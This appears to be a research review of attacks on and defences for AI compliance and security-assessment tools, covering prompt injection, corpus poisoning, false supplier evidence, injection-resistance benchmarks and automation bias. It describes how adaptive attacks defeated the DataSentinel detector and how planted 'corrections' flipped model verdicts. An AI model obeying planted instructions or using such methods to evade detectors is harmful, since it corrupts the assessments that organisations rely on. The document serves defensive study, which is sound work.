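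Security companies have the opposite incentive when they find an attempt in malware. Koi's article, for example, ends with an invitation to book a product demonstration. Reports of attempts on malware scanners are therefore likely to be common whether or not the attempts work, and their number is weak evidence of how often anyone attacks compliance tools.

A simple calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose that N successful attacks have taken place and that each has the same independent chance q of becoming public. The probability of seeing no reports at all is then

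P(no reports) = (1 − q)^N.

If q is 1%, there is a 61% chance that 50 successful attacks would produce no public report. With 300 attacks the chance falls to 5%, so a lack of reports would be fair evidence against abuse on that scale. Nobody knows the value of q, and if it is below 1%, a lack of reports is weaker evidence.

There is also reason to think such attacks really are rare. Malware authors are usually anonymous, but a supplier's name is on the documents it submits, and a hidden instruction is hard to explain as an honest mistake. A supplier caught with one could lose the contract and its reputation. That risk may not deter everyone, since the 31 companies in Microsoft's study were legitimate businesses promoting themselves under their own names.

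## How well do the technical defences work?

Developers can defend an assessment tool at the prompt, by trying to stop the model from following instructions in the evidence. They can also defend the corpus, by keeping planted documents out or reducing the influence of those that get in. No published study appears to have tested either kind of defence on a compliance tool. The available results come from chatbots, software agents, general-knowledge questions and network monitoring.

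Many of these tests also use weaker attacks than a determined attacker would. Xu and colleagues reviewed 56 papers on defending RAG systems and found that few included a test against an attacker who knew about the defence.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defence is to tell the model which text it should not obey. A developer can put tags around the evidence, or repeat the task after it so that the developer's instruction comes last. Software can also paraphrase the evidence before the model reads it, which may break up a planted instruction.

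In Pandey and Bhujang's log study, tags cut the average success rate of planted text only from 26.6% to 17.3%, even though none of the attacks adapted to the tags. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, summarise earlier tests of such methods and conclude that the methods had limited effect and could make a tool worse at its normal work.

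Paraphrasing has a drawback in compliance work, where exact wording matters. If a paraphrase changed "staff should mask card numbers" to "staff must mask card numbers", a recommendation would become a rule, and the tool might pass a missing control.

### Detecting injected instructions

A detector checks a text before the main model reads it and flags anything that seems to contain an instruction. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples of clean and contaminated text. Others use a second language model to check whether the text contains an injection.

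Choudhary and colleagues studied a cleverer design called known-answer detection. The detector gives a second model a trivial task, such as repeating a secret code, followed by the suspicious text. If the model returns the code, the text is probably harmless. Otherwise, the model has probably followed an instruction in the text, and the detector raises an alarm. DataSentinel, one such detector, uses a model trained to be especially easy to distract, and it was almost perfectly accurate against existing attacks.

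Choudhary and colleagues then wrote an adaptive attack that needed no access to the internals of either model. It cut the detection rate to as low as 1.5%, and the main model carried out the planted instruction in up to 88% of attempts. They blame the detector's design, which puts its own instruction and the untrusted text into one prompt, just as the vulnerable tool does. DataSentinel's extra training made this weakness worse, because a model that readily follows planted instructions is also easier for an attacker to steer.

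These are the worst results for one family of detectors, and others may perform better. But they show that a near-perfect score against known attacks can be almost useless for predicting how a detector will perform against an attacker who has studied it.

False alarms are another difficulty. Security policies are full of legitimate commands, such as "do not open attachments from unknown senders", which a detector may mistake for planted instructions. Planted instructions are also probably rare. If 10 documents in 10,000 contain one, a detector that catches 99% of those but flags 1% of the clean documents would raise about 10 correct alarms and 100 false ones. Staff who check 100 harmless documents may stop checking carefully.

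### Training models to rank instructions by source

Developers can also train the model itself to follow an instruction hierarchy, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o-mini. The developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, while instructions in a document or web page carry no authority. OpenAI now combines this with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red produces injections and the model learns to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task.

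Recent models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. In OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, instructions hidden in emails, files and web pages succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, gave a rate of 0.21%. Attempts by users to override the developer's instructions failed 99.99% of the time.

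OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train and to test Astra, so Astra may have learned to resist that attacker in particular. A benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist attack, provides an outside check. The benchmark hides instructions in material that an agent reads while writing code, calling tools or operating a computer. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The Claude figures below come from Anthropic's tests, as reported by The Decoder.

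| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |

The two companies reported their results separately and may have used different selections of attacks, so the table shows each company's progress more reliably than the gap between them.

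A rough calculation puts OpenAI's two tests on the same scale. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of success, then

P(at least one success in 15) = 1 − (1 − p)^15.

A result of 27.0% corresponds to a p of about 2.1%, and 8.5% to about 0.6%. By this estimate, the success rate per attempt fell to between a third and a quarter of its old value on Gray Swan's attacks. On OpenAI's own test, it fell to about an eighteenth. The tests differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that part of Astra's improvement is specific to the attacks it was trained on.

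Gray Swan's attacks weren't adaptive either. OpenAI used a version with 1,810 attacks collected in the first months of 2026, before Astra's release, so the people who wrote them couldn't have studied Astra.

The Decoder also reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a true success rate of around 2%. Earlier in 2026, VentureBeat reported that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, persistent attackers got past the defences more than half the time. The tests were different, so the gap between the two results is not an exact measure of progress.

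The figures above are slightly behind the newest releases, because Anthropic's system card of November 2026 covers prompt injection again, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). They still support the view that leading models now reject the great majority of known injections. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

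Even at a success rate of 0.21% per attempt, 1,000 attempts would produce about two successes. TechRepublic points out that such percentages are the share of attempts that succeeded in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in everyday use.

For assessment tools, the larger doubt is what the tests count as a successful attack. Gray Swan's scenarios involve harmful actions such as stealing data, deleting files or making unauthorised payments, whereas an assessed party only needs the model to write a milder finding. In Watson and colleagues' compliance experiment, Claude Sonnet resisted nearly every other kind of injection but failed 45% of the falsification trials. A model could do very well on the agent benchmarks and still accept a planted "correction" to a supplier's answers.

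The choice of model also matters. ReCon and similar tools use small open models, and the results for Astra and Opus 5 are not evidence of how those models would perform.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the decision

The defences above are meant to make the model behave correctly. Choudhary and colleagues contrast them with system-level defences, which are designed on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey planted text. The software around the model limits what can happen when it does, by controlling where data can go and which actions can follow. These designs are meant to provide strong guarantees, but they may make the system less capable.

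An assessment tool could use one model to read a supplier's documents, without giving it access to email, the internet or other suppliers' files. The model would be able to output only a few fixed values, such as "covered", "not covered" or "not mentioned", and an ordinary program would turn these into a verdict. A planted instruction to email the file to a stranger would fail because the model cannot send email.

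But an instruction to answer "covered" could still succeed, and the program would then produce a false pass despite following its own rules correctly. Pandey and Bhujang saw this with fixed answers, where false claims of authority still flipped 33% of labels. This is hard to prevent because an assessment tool has to base its verdict on the untrusted text, whereas an email assistant can keep strangers' messages from influencing which files it sends.

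Isolation still helps contain the damage. If the software reads each supplier's documents separately, one supplier's planted text cannot change another's rating or alter the framework library.

### Demoting suspicious documents

Defences of the corpus have received less attention than attacks on it. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 42 papers cover attacks that start with poisoned content, but only four of the 56 defence papers mainly protect or repair the corpus. Most of the others work on passages after retrieval or protect confidential data. All but two of the 56 assume that the attacker chooses targets in advance. That assumption is reasonable for a compliance tool, whose queries cover the same controls every time, but unrealistic for a chatbot.

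Apurba, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection*, tested a defence that ranks suspicious documents lower in the search results. Their system, RAG-IDS, compares a network connection with five similar past records and classifies it as harmless or as one of nine kinds of attack. This task is only loosely related to compliance assessment, because the records describe network traffic and each one has a label.

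The planted records described malicious traffic but had the label "benign". RAG-IDS gives a record penalties for

- low similarity to the connection under review
- a label that does not fit the content
- wording that resembles known injections.

To check labels, the software calculates the average vector of each class. A record labelled "benign" should lie close to the benign average. If it lies closer to the average for some kind of attack, it receives a penalty:

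label penalty = (distance to stated class − distance to nearest class) / distance to stated class

For example, a record at a distance of 0.8 from the benign average and 0.4 from an attack average gets a penalty of 0.5. The software adds up the three penalties, multiplies the sum by 0.3 and subtracts the result from the record's search score. This record would lose 0.15 and might drop out of the top five, but it would stay in the corpus.

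Apurba and colleagues measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare kinds of attack the same weight as common traffic. The results are averages of three runs with 499 connections each.

| Planted records, relative to a corpus of 2,000 | No defence | With defence | Reported "recovery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 | – |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 | 0.89 |
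| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 | 0.57 |

The recovery figures make the defence look more effective than it is. Recovery is the defended score divided by the score on a clean corpus, so it includes performance the system would have kept without the defence. At 30% poisoning, the system kept 57% of its normal score with the defence and 62% without it. The defence helped only at 1% poisoning, and that gain was smaller than the variation between runs.

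Apurba and colleagues explain that demotion can also displace useful clean records. They call the label check the main contributor to robustness. But in a separate run at 10% and 30% poisoning, every version that included the label check scored slightly lower than the system with no defence. A stricter filter that deleted records did even worse.

Clean records, rather than the reordering defence, protected the system against injected instructions. When one of the five retrieved records contained an instruction, the label flipped in only 0.6% to 2.4% of cases, depending on the wording, because the four clean records outweighed the planted text. When the system retrieved a single record, the label flipped in 35% to 55% of cases, and the defence had no effect because there was nothing to reorder. With five records, the defence lowered the macro-F1 for three of the five kinds of planted instruction,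 in one case from 0.240 to 0.161.

A compliance tool might get similar protection from clean neighbours when several documents describe the same control, but less when the control is missing.

RAG-IDS was also inaccurate before any attack, which makes the defence hard to judge. It scored 0.27 on a clean corpus, while XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that uses no language model, scored 0.68 on the same queries. The test also favoured the defence, because the software calculated the class averages before anyone planted records, and no attacker adapted to the label check.

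The label check would be hard to apply to policy documents. It detects records whose labels contradict their content, but a false statement that a company masks all card numbers contains no such contradiction. The statement's vector would lie close to those of true statements about masking.

### Filtering by wording

PoisonedRAG's planted texts have to match the question and also push a particular answer, so they tend to be dense with words from both. FilterRAG uses this trait to detect planted texts. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues (2025) had a small language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately. The software then counted how often words similar to those in the question and answer appeared in the passage, divided this by the number of different words in the passage, and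 discarded passages that scored above a threshold.

On HotpotQA questions with GPT-3.5, the filter cut the attack success rate from 94% to 8.2%. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer to 8% of the questions even with a clean corpus, so the filter removed nearly all of the attack's effect. Accuracy was slightly lower than on a clean corpus, at 88.1% compared with 91.3%. The drop was larger on Natural Questions, from 83.1% to 75.6%.

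The test covered only PoisonedRAG, the attack the researchers designed the filter to stop, and every retrieved set contained two planted and two clean passages. The filter's threshold also needs careful tuning. With GPT-4 on MS-MARCO, accuracy was 84% at the default threshold but 62% at half that value, because the filter discarded too many good passages. At two and a half times the default, the attack succeeded 54% of the time.

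FilterRAG could wrongly flag good passages more often in a compliance tool. An honest policy paragraph on data masking repeats the control's vocabulary and states plainly that the company masks data. FilterRAG treats this trait as suspicious, although such a paragraph is the best evidence the tool could find.

### Ranking sources by credibility

A convincing false report may have nothing unusual in its wording. *AuthRank* (Jia, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore assesses a document by how much other documents support it. It adapts PageRank, the method Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. It is intended for threat intelligence, where reports come from many different writers.

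Threat reports rarely cite one another, so a language model has to infer the links. It compares pairs of documents on similar subjects and rates from 0 to 1 how far the newer one continues the discussion in the older one. That rating becomes the weight of a link from the newer document to the older. The score A of document d is then

A(d) = 0.15/n + 0.85 × Σ A(j) × w(j,d) / W(j),

where n is the number of documents, the sum covers every document j that links to d, w(j,d) is the weight of that link, and W(j) is the total weight of all links from j. A document scores highly if documents that themselves score highly build on it. AuthRank then lowers the scores of old documents, adds credit for authors whose earlier work scored well, and rescales everything to between 0 and 1.

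To answer a question that needs k passages, the software retrieves the 2k passages most similar to the question, then keeps the k with the highest AuthRank. Searching by similarity first prevents a famous but irrelevant document from being selected. The model receives the AuthRank scores along with the passages.

AuthRank improved accuracy by about 10–15% in most cases on a version of MS-MARCO poisoned with one to five planted texts per question. The dataset doesn't record authors or dates, so the test covered only AuthRank's use of links.

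Jia and colleagues also tried AuthRank on about 300 excerpts from security companies' reports, news and Wikipedia. They asked five questions about known hacking groups and planted ten false passages for each. The model answered four correctly. For example, it said that the group Cozy Bear is linked to Russia, although the planted passages claimed it was linked to China. A Wikipedia article that scored 0.92 outranked the best planted passage, which scored 0.31. On the fifth question, the search found only planted passages, all with low scores, and the model declined to answer.

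Five questions are too few to estimate a success rate, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. They also do not report how the model answered these five without AuthRank. The model's training data may have included some of the answers, since groups such as Cozy Bear are well documented.

Another example does compare the model's answers with and without AuthRank. An attacker published a blog post calling a new internet address harmless, then used the address in an attack. The model repeated the blog post's claim without AuthRank, but responded that it did not know when AuthRank was used. The second answer is better, but it still doesn't identify the address as malicious.

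In all these tests, the attacker does not know about AuthRank. An attacker who did could try to make planted documents look well supported, and Jia and colleagues leave this for later work. They also warn that a genuine report from a new author gets a low score for the same reason as a planted one. This is a problem in threat intelligence, where the first report of a new attack is often the most valuable. They did not measure how many genuine reports AuthRank would suppress.

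AuthRank suits public threat reports better than the assessed party's own documents. A supplier's policy, procedure and questionnaire may all say that it tests its backups, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation because the supplier wrote all three.

### Certified answers

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no planted text can change the answer as long as the number of planted passages stays below a limit. RobustRAG, a 2024 design that Xu and colleagues describe, does this by having the model answer the question separately from each passage, after which the software combines the answers. A planted passage can spoil the answer drawn from it but cannot influence how the model reads the other passages.

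A simple vote shows the principle. Suppose a tool reads five reports about a break-in. Four lead the model to name group A and one leads it to name group B. If an attacker replaces one of the four with a planted report, the vote becomes 3 to 2 and A still wins. If the attacker replaces two, B wins by 3 to 2. Each planted report can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so the answer is safe if

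votes for winner − votes for runner-up > 2 × number of planted passages.

Here the lead is 3, which is more than 2, so the answer is safe against one planted report, but less than 4, so it isn't safe against two.

Certified accuracy is the share of questions for which the answer is correct and the guarantee holds. Xu and colleagues report that RobustRAG's certified accuracy was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 31–38% on the same kind of question with open answers. These are minimum figures even against an attacker who knows the defence, so accuracy against a particular attack may be higher.

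The guarantee no longer holds when the number of planted passages exceeds the limit. In the original PoisonedRAG experiment, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted, so no vote among them could have produced the correct answer. ReliabilityRAG, a later design that looks for a consistent majority among the documents, also depends on most of them being genuine.

Voting works poorly on compliance evidence because most policies mention a control only once or twice. Suppose a company doesn't mask card numbers, but one of the five passages the software checks contains a false sentence, planted or not, claiming that it does. The other four passages cover other subjects. If the software ignores passages that don't mention masking, the false sentence wins 1 to 0. If it counts them as votes for "missing", the false sentence loses 4 to 1, but so would a true sentence at a company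 that does mask its data. Voting would work better on questions that several independent sources address, such as who was behind a well-known attack.

Isolated reading can also miss findings that depend on two passages. Page 10 of a policy might require masking and page 40 might exempt the customer-support system, and a model that reads the pages separately cannot connect the rule to its exemption.

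### Protecting the index

An organisation can also stop unauthorised people from writing to the corpus. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes a system called SAG, which encrypts each user's text and vectors before storing them. Only someone with that user's key can read or add to them. Shared documents get a message authentication code, a short value calculated from the content and a secret key. If somebody alters a document without the key, its code no longer matches and the system rejects the document.

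Zhou and colleagues tested the defence against eight poisoning attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, on four collections of emails, medical conversations, legislation and financial news. None succeeded, because the planted text never reached the model. The tests therefore did not measure what happens once a false document gets past the defence. The security proofs also assume that special hardware keeps the keys safe.

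This kind of protection suits the framework library, where few people need write access and an official text exists for comparison. It helps less with supplier assessment, because suppliers have permission to upload their own answers and the system would encrypt and authenticate false answers just as it would true ones. MORSECORP's incorrect security score would have passed such a check because the company did submit it. Zhou and colleagues also say that their design may be less effective where many users' uploads feed one shared index.

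### Which defence addresses which problem?

The "planted documents" column below covers documents that contain false information but no instructions. The last column covers false statements in evidence that the assessed party is entitled to submit.

| Defence | Injected instructions | Planted documents | False evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking untrusted text | Some protection | No | No |
| Detectors | Good against known attacks; one leading design failed against an adaptive attacker | No | No |
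| Training models to rank instructions | Strong in late-2026 agent tests; little evidence on altered findings | No | No |
| Isolation designs | Limit harmful actions; the verdict can still change | Contain the damage at most | No |
| Demotion (RAG-IDS) | No clear benefit beyond that of clean neighbours | No clear benefit in its own test | No |
| Wording filter (FilterRAG) | Not tested | Strong against PoisonedRAG; other attacks not tested | No, and it may remove good evidence |
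| Credibility ranking (AuthRank) | Not tested | Promising in small tests with an unaware attacker | Only if independent sources cover the subject |
| Certified voting (RobustRAG) | Yes, up to a fixed number of passages | Yes, up to a fixed number of passages | Only if true passages clearly outnumber false ones |
| Encryption and integrity checks | Only against people without write access | Only against people without write access | No |

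## What changes when the tool decides which controls are adopted?

Since no technical defence stops every distorted finding, the harm depends partly on what the organisation does with the tool's output. An error in a summary may have no effect if an assessor checks the original document, but the same error could leave a system unprotected for years if the tool chooses and installs the controls.

### Four degrees of reliance

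An organisation can use a tool to summarise evidence, to score risks, to recommend controls, or to select controls and carry out the changes.

| What the tool does | Effect of a distorted output | Who could still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Summarises the evidence | A finding disappears or sounds milder | An assessor who reads the original documents |
| Scores risks or controls | A serious gap drops down the list of priorities | An assessor who compares the score with the evidence |
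| Recommends controls | The plan omits a necessary control or includes a useless one | The manager who approves the plan, if they know what it should contain |
| Selects controls and carries out the changes | The system goes without a necessary control or loses one it had | Staff who test the system afterwards, or the next auditor |

A control missing from a recommended plan is as hard to notice as a finding missing from a summary, because the manager has to think of it unprompted. If the tool also carries out the plan, people might not check for missing controls until a test or a break-in reveals one.

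Security teams seem to use LLMs mostly for less risky tasks. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a paper on building an AI assistant for a security operations centre, cites an analysis of 3,090 queries from 45 analysts over ten months. The analysts mainly used LLMs to interpret technical data and improve their writing, and made decisions themselves. The paper also cites a study of 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written entirely by a model often omitted critical details or contained errors, so an omission caused by planted text would look much like an ordinary one.

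Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* and identified 15 uses of LLMs in security work. According to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026), 78% of practitioners in this year's SANS survey actively used AI in their cybersecurity strategy, up from half of practitioners a year earlier. That figure doesn't show how many let AI choose controls.

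No published test appears to cover a compliance tool that selects and installs controls by itself. The closest systems tested are Shah's debugging agents, described above, some of which followed instructions planted in logs.

### A worked example

The following example uses invented figures to illustrate how a small distortion can reverse a decision. A control costs $40,000 a year. It reduces the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 5% to 2%. On average it saves

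(5% − 2%) × $2,000,000 = $60,000 a year,

which is $20,000 more than it costs, so the organisation should adopt it.

Now suppose that planted text leads the tool to estimate the present chance of a loss at 3%. The estimated saving becomes

(3% − 2%) × $2,000,000 = $20,000 a year,

and the organisation rejects the control. The decision flips when the estimate falls below 4%, because the saving is then less than $40,000. An error of just over one percentage point is enough, and few reviewers could say with confidence whether the true chance was 5% or 3%.

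Even with the present chance correctly set at 5%, the organisation would reject the control if the tool put the loss below about $1.33 million, or the remaining chance with the control in place above 3%.

The threshold also depends on how the tool models the control. The calculation above assumes that the control reduces the chance to 2%, whatever it was before. If the control instead removes 60% of the risk, an estimate of 3% gives a saving of $36,000. The organisation still rejects the control, but the threshold falls from 4% to 3.3%.

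A small underestimate of the risk is enough to make an organisation reject controls that barely pay for themselves. If this control cost only $10,000 a year, the organisation would not reject it unless the tool put the present chance below 2.5%, half its true value.

Rejecting the control saves $40,000 a year but leaves the annual chance of a loss at 5%. If each year is independent, the chance of at least one such loss within five years is 23%, compared with 10% with the control.

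### Models that rate risk lower than experts do

A tool can also underestimate risk when nobody is attacking it. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* gave five models and 50 IT and security professionals the same file of a fictional supplier's answers to 18 questions, one for each of the CIS Controls. Most answers were positive, but in some the supplier admitted weaknesses, such as a software inventory that covered only 85% of the company's programs. Both groups rated the risk from each answer from 0 (low) to 10 (high).

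| Rater | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| Senior and specialist professionals (32) | 3.87 |
| Less senior professionals (18) | 3.12 |
| ChatGPT 5 | 2.92 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.69 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 1.50 |

The five models averaged 1.94 and the 50 professionals 3.60, a gap of 1.66 points. The gap between the models and the senior professionals alone was 1.93 points. The models largely agreed with the professionals about which answers were more worrying (correlation 0.81), but their average was lower on all 18 questions. Only ChatGPT 5 scored close to any human group, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the less senior professionals.

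The professionals and the models differed most on the supplier's hardware inventory, which covered about 98% of its equipment. The professionals rated the risk at 3.7 on average and the models at 1.2. The professionals may have worried about the missing 2%, or doubted the supplier's favourable account of itself.

These scores don't show who was right, because a fictional supplier has no true level of risk. The professionals also disagreed widely, with a standard deviation of 2.44 points. The models' average was only about 0.7 standard deviations below the human average, so a typical model score would not have stood out among the professionals' scores. The test covered only one supplier, and all five models date from 2025.

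If the models do underestimate risk, manipulation becomes harder to notice, because an assessed party that wants a pass would also push the risk score down. ReCon's mistakes, too, tended to be false passes. A reviewer who is used to risk scores that are too low has little reason to suspect an attack when they see another low score.

Manipulation can be harder to notice when the tool often scores honest suppliers too low. Suppose, as an invented example, that one supplier in 100 manipulates the tool and always gets a score that an expert would consider too low. If the tool also scores 5% of honest suppliers too low, about one in six of the low scores comes from manipulation, and a reviewer might reasonably investigate all of them. If it scores half of the honest suppliers too low, the share falls to about one in 50, and most reviewers would attribute the low scores to the tool's usual optimistic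 bias.

An organisation that knew about the bias could add 1.66 points to every score. The average would then match the professionals', but the correction would not identify which scores an attacker had lowered.

A large enough honest bias could also cause the organisation in the worked example to reject its control. In the study, the models' average score was 54% of the professionals' average. If a tool understated the chance of a loss in the same proportion, it would report a 5% chance as 2.7%, which is below the 4% at which the decision changes. This calculation is only illustrative, because the study used scores from 0 to 10, not probabilities.

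### How one error can last and spread

When a tool wrongly dismisses an alert, the direct damage is usually limited to one incident. If it wrongly omits a control, the organisation stays open to every attack the control would have stopped, until somebody adds it. This follows from what controls do, but no study has tracked an omission caused by an AI tool. In a case that did not involve AI, MORSECORP's false security score stayed on the official record for more than two years.

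An attacker could also distort the tool's choice of controls months before trying to break in, when there is no intrusion to detect, and would then know which protection was missing. In log triage, the attacker has to mislead the tool while leaving traces of the attack in the same logs. The early attack is also an inference, since none of the incidents described above followed this pattern. It could easily fail, because the organisation might adopt the control for another reason.

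A shared framework library creates a different risk, because one omission can affect every organisation that uses it. If 200 organisations each compile their own list of controls, and each has an independent 5% chance of overlooking a particular control, about ten will lack it. If all 200 use one vendor's library, which has the same 5% chance of omitting the control, the expected number is still ten, but either all of them will lack it or none will. An attacker who altered the library could cause all 200 to lack the control, though nobody appears to have measured how likely that is.

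LLM advice may make defences more alike even without a shared library. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave security tasks to 21 master's students, ten of whom could use an LLM. The LLM users' ratings of security policies varied less, and 90% of them suggested multi-factor login for protecting passwords. The students without an LLM suggested some sensible measures that the LLM users did not, such as fingerprint login. The groups were too small to show how whole organisations would behave.

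Some compliance software copies one answer to many places. In *The Amplifier Effect*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) inspected the code of two EU-funded compliance platforms they are involved in developing, CYBERFORT and CYBER-BRIDGE, which are built for small and medium-sized companies. Both platforms link similar questions from different control frameworks and regulations. When a user saves an answer, the software copies it and its evidence file to every linked question. The links form chains, so if question A is linked to B and B to C, an answer to A also reaches C.

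Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of claims that rest on one answer as

1 + average number of links per question × (number of frameworks − 1).

With three links per question and four frameworks, this gives 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 claims. The paper describes the formula as an upper bound, because the actual number depends on how many questions a platform has linked.

In their example, a company answers "yes" when asked whether its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities, and attaches a scan report. The platform then answers "yes" to three more questions, including whether the company's products are free of known exploitable vulnerabilities. If the scan covered only one of the product's three components, all four answers rely on the same incomplete report, though the user gave only the first.

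AI can widen the effect in two ways. On both platforms, an AI service proposes new links between questions, and each link that a user accepts lets later answers carry over to more questions. CYBER-BRIDGE also has an assistant that drafts answers to several similar questions, and the user can accept all the drafts at once.

Kekatos and colleagues established that the copying happens, but they did not measure how often a wrong answer spreads. They are concerned with honest mistakes and overly favourable answers, though the software would copy a deliberately false answer in the same way. They also compared the designs of 13 compliance and risk tools, and their own two platforms were among the most exposed. They had only public information about the 11 commercial products.

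The copying is meant to spare small companies from answering the same question several times. It also means that correcting one answer could correct all the copies, if the software passes on corrections as readily as errors.

Errors can also build up if a tool searches its own earlier reports. If a false statement leads to a pass in each of the first two years, in the third year the tool may retrieve two reports that support the statement, even though both relied on it. A defence that counts agreeing documents, such as the voting method described above, could then reinforce the error. This is also an inference from how such tools are designed, and nobody appears to have measured the effect in a compliance product.

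### What practitioners would let a tool do

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) asked 12 safety and security experts to try an LLM tool on a real project, a fleet of self-driving forestry machines. The tool used RAG to search 33 documents, including an earlier risk assessment for a railway system. Each expert spent 10 to 15 minutes with it, then gave an interview and completed a survey.

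None of the experts found the risk assessment the tool wrote trustworthy. Eight found parts of it inaccurate, and nine said that information was missing. Some of its risk levels seemed arbitrary, with no clear reasoning behind them. One expert with 30 years' experience said it was dangerous when a user without security knowledge "blindly trusts what it gives".

Yet ten of the 12 said they would use the tool to support their work. Nine thought it would be useful for criticising an assessment already written by a person, for example by pointing out gaps in the planned protection. Some also thought its rather general list of risks could help, because specialists sometimes concentrate on unusual dangers and forget obvious ones.

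A tool used in this way can do less harm. If planted text causes it to miss a gap, the expert's own assessment still stands. But if the tool writes the first draft, the expert has to notice what it left out.

The experts' low opinion of the draft is weak evidence about current models, because the tool ran on the smallest version of Llama 2, from 2023. Eleven of the 12 experts also worked for the same organisation. Their preference for using the tool as a second reader may be more likely to hold for newer models, since it depends less on model quality.

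### How far people defer to automated advice

When a tool only recommends controls, somebody still has to approve them, and that person may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on LLMs that look for vulnerabilities in software, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias causes. Errors of commission are following wrong advice, and errors of omission are missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A manager who buys a useless control on the tool's advice makes an error of commission, while one who doesn't notice that a control is missing from the plan makes an error of omission.

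*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) measured deference to an LLM among 58 participants who were not security professionals. One group sorted phishing emails from genuine ones, and the other looked for intrusions in records of network traffic. Participants worked both alone and with an LLM.

| What the participant did | Phishing | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a wrong answer after correct AI advice | 14 | 14 |
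| Changed a right answer after wrong AI advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite correct AI advice | 8 | 6 |

The participants therefore abandoned a correct answer in eight cases and ignored good advice in 14. In the phishing task, confident wording made the odds of their following the advice about 4.8 times as high. So planted text that made a tool sound certain could have more influence than text that only changed its answer, though Tariq and colleagues did not test any attacks.

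People can learn to distrust a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments. Participants discussed a series of science, logic and probability questions with an AI assistant and then gave a final answer to each. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

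| Assistant's record | Persuaded people who received feedback | Persuaded people who received none |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the participants did not learn to trust the reliable assistant more than the unreliable one. This matters for security controls because mistakes about them, like the false pass on backups described above, may take years to show. If no disaster happens, a manager's decision to reject a control will look right even though the risk was real.

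Feedback did not protect everyone. In the first experiment, after an assistant had been wrong four times in a row, 61% of participants still switched to its answer on a fifth question that they had been unsure about. About 40% would have switched by chance.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in security assessment. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible, and conversations were much more persuasive than a short written hint. An assessment report is somewhere between the two, since it contains arguments but doesn't respond to objections.

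Other studies found that people trust security advice less when they think it comes from an AI. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. Each report ended with a recommendation that the researchers attributed to either a human expert or an AI. The students disagreed with the recommendation more often when it was attributed to an AI, though they did not consider the AI more biased. Utrecht University's *How AI Shapes Our Security Decisions* describes a pilot study with a similar result for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to approve a software update, but gives no figures.

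These findings may be compatible with those of Jones and colleagues. The Dutch studies changed the label and kept the advice the same, whereas Jones and colleagues had the model write its own arguments. People may be suspicious of AI in general and still accept a particular answer because it is well argued. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded participants more often than human advisers did (83% against 65%).

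The effort needed to correct a tool also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra work. Accepting a tool's pass on backups takes one click, but checking it may mean calling the supplier and reading test records.

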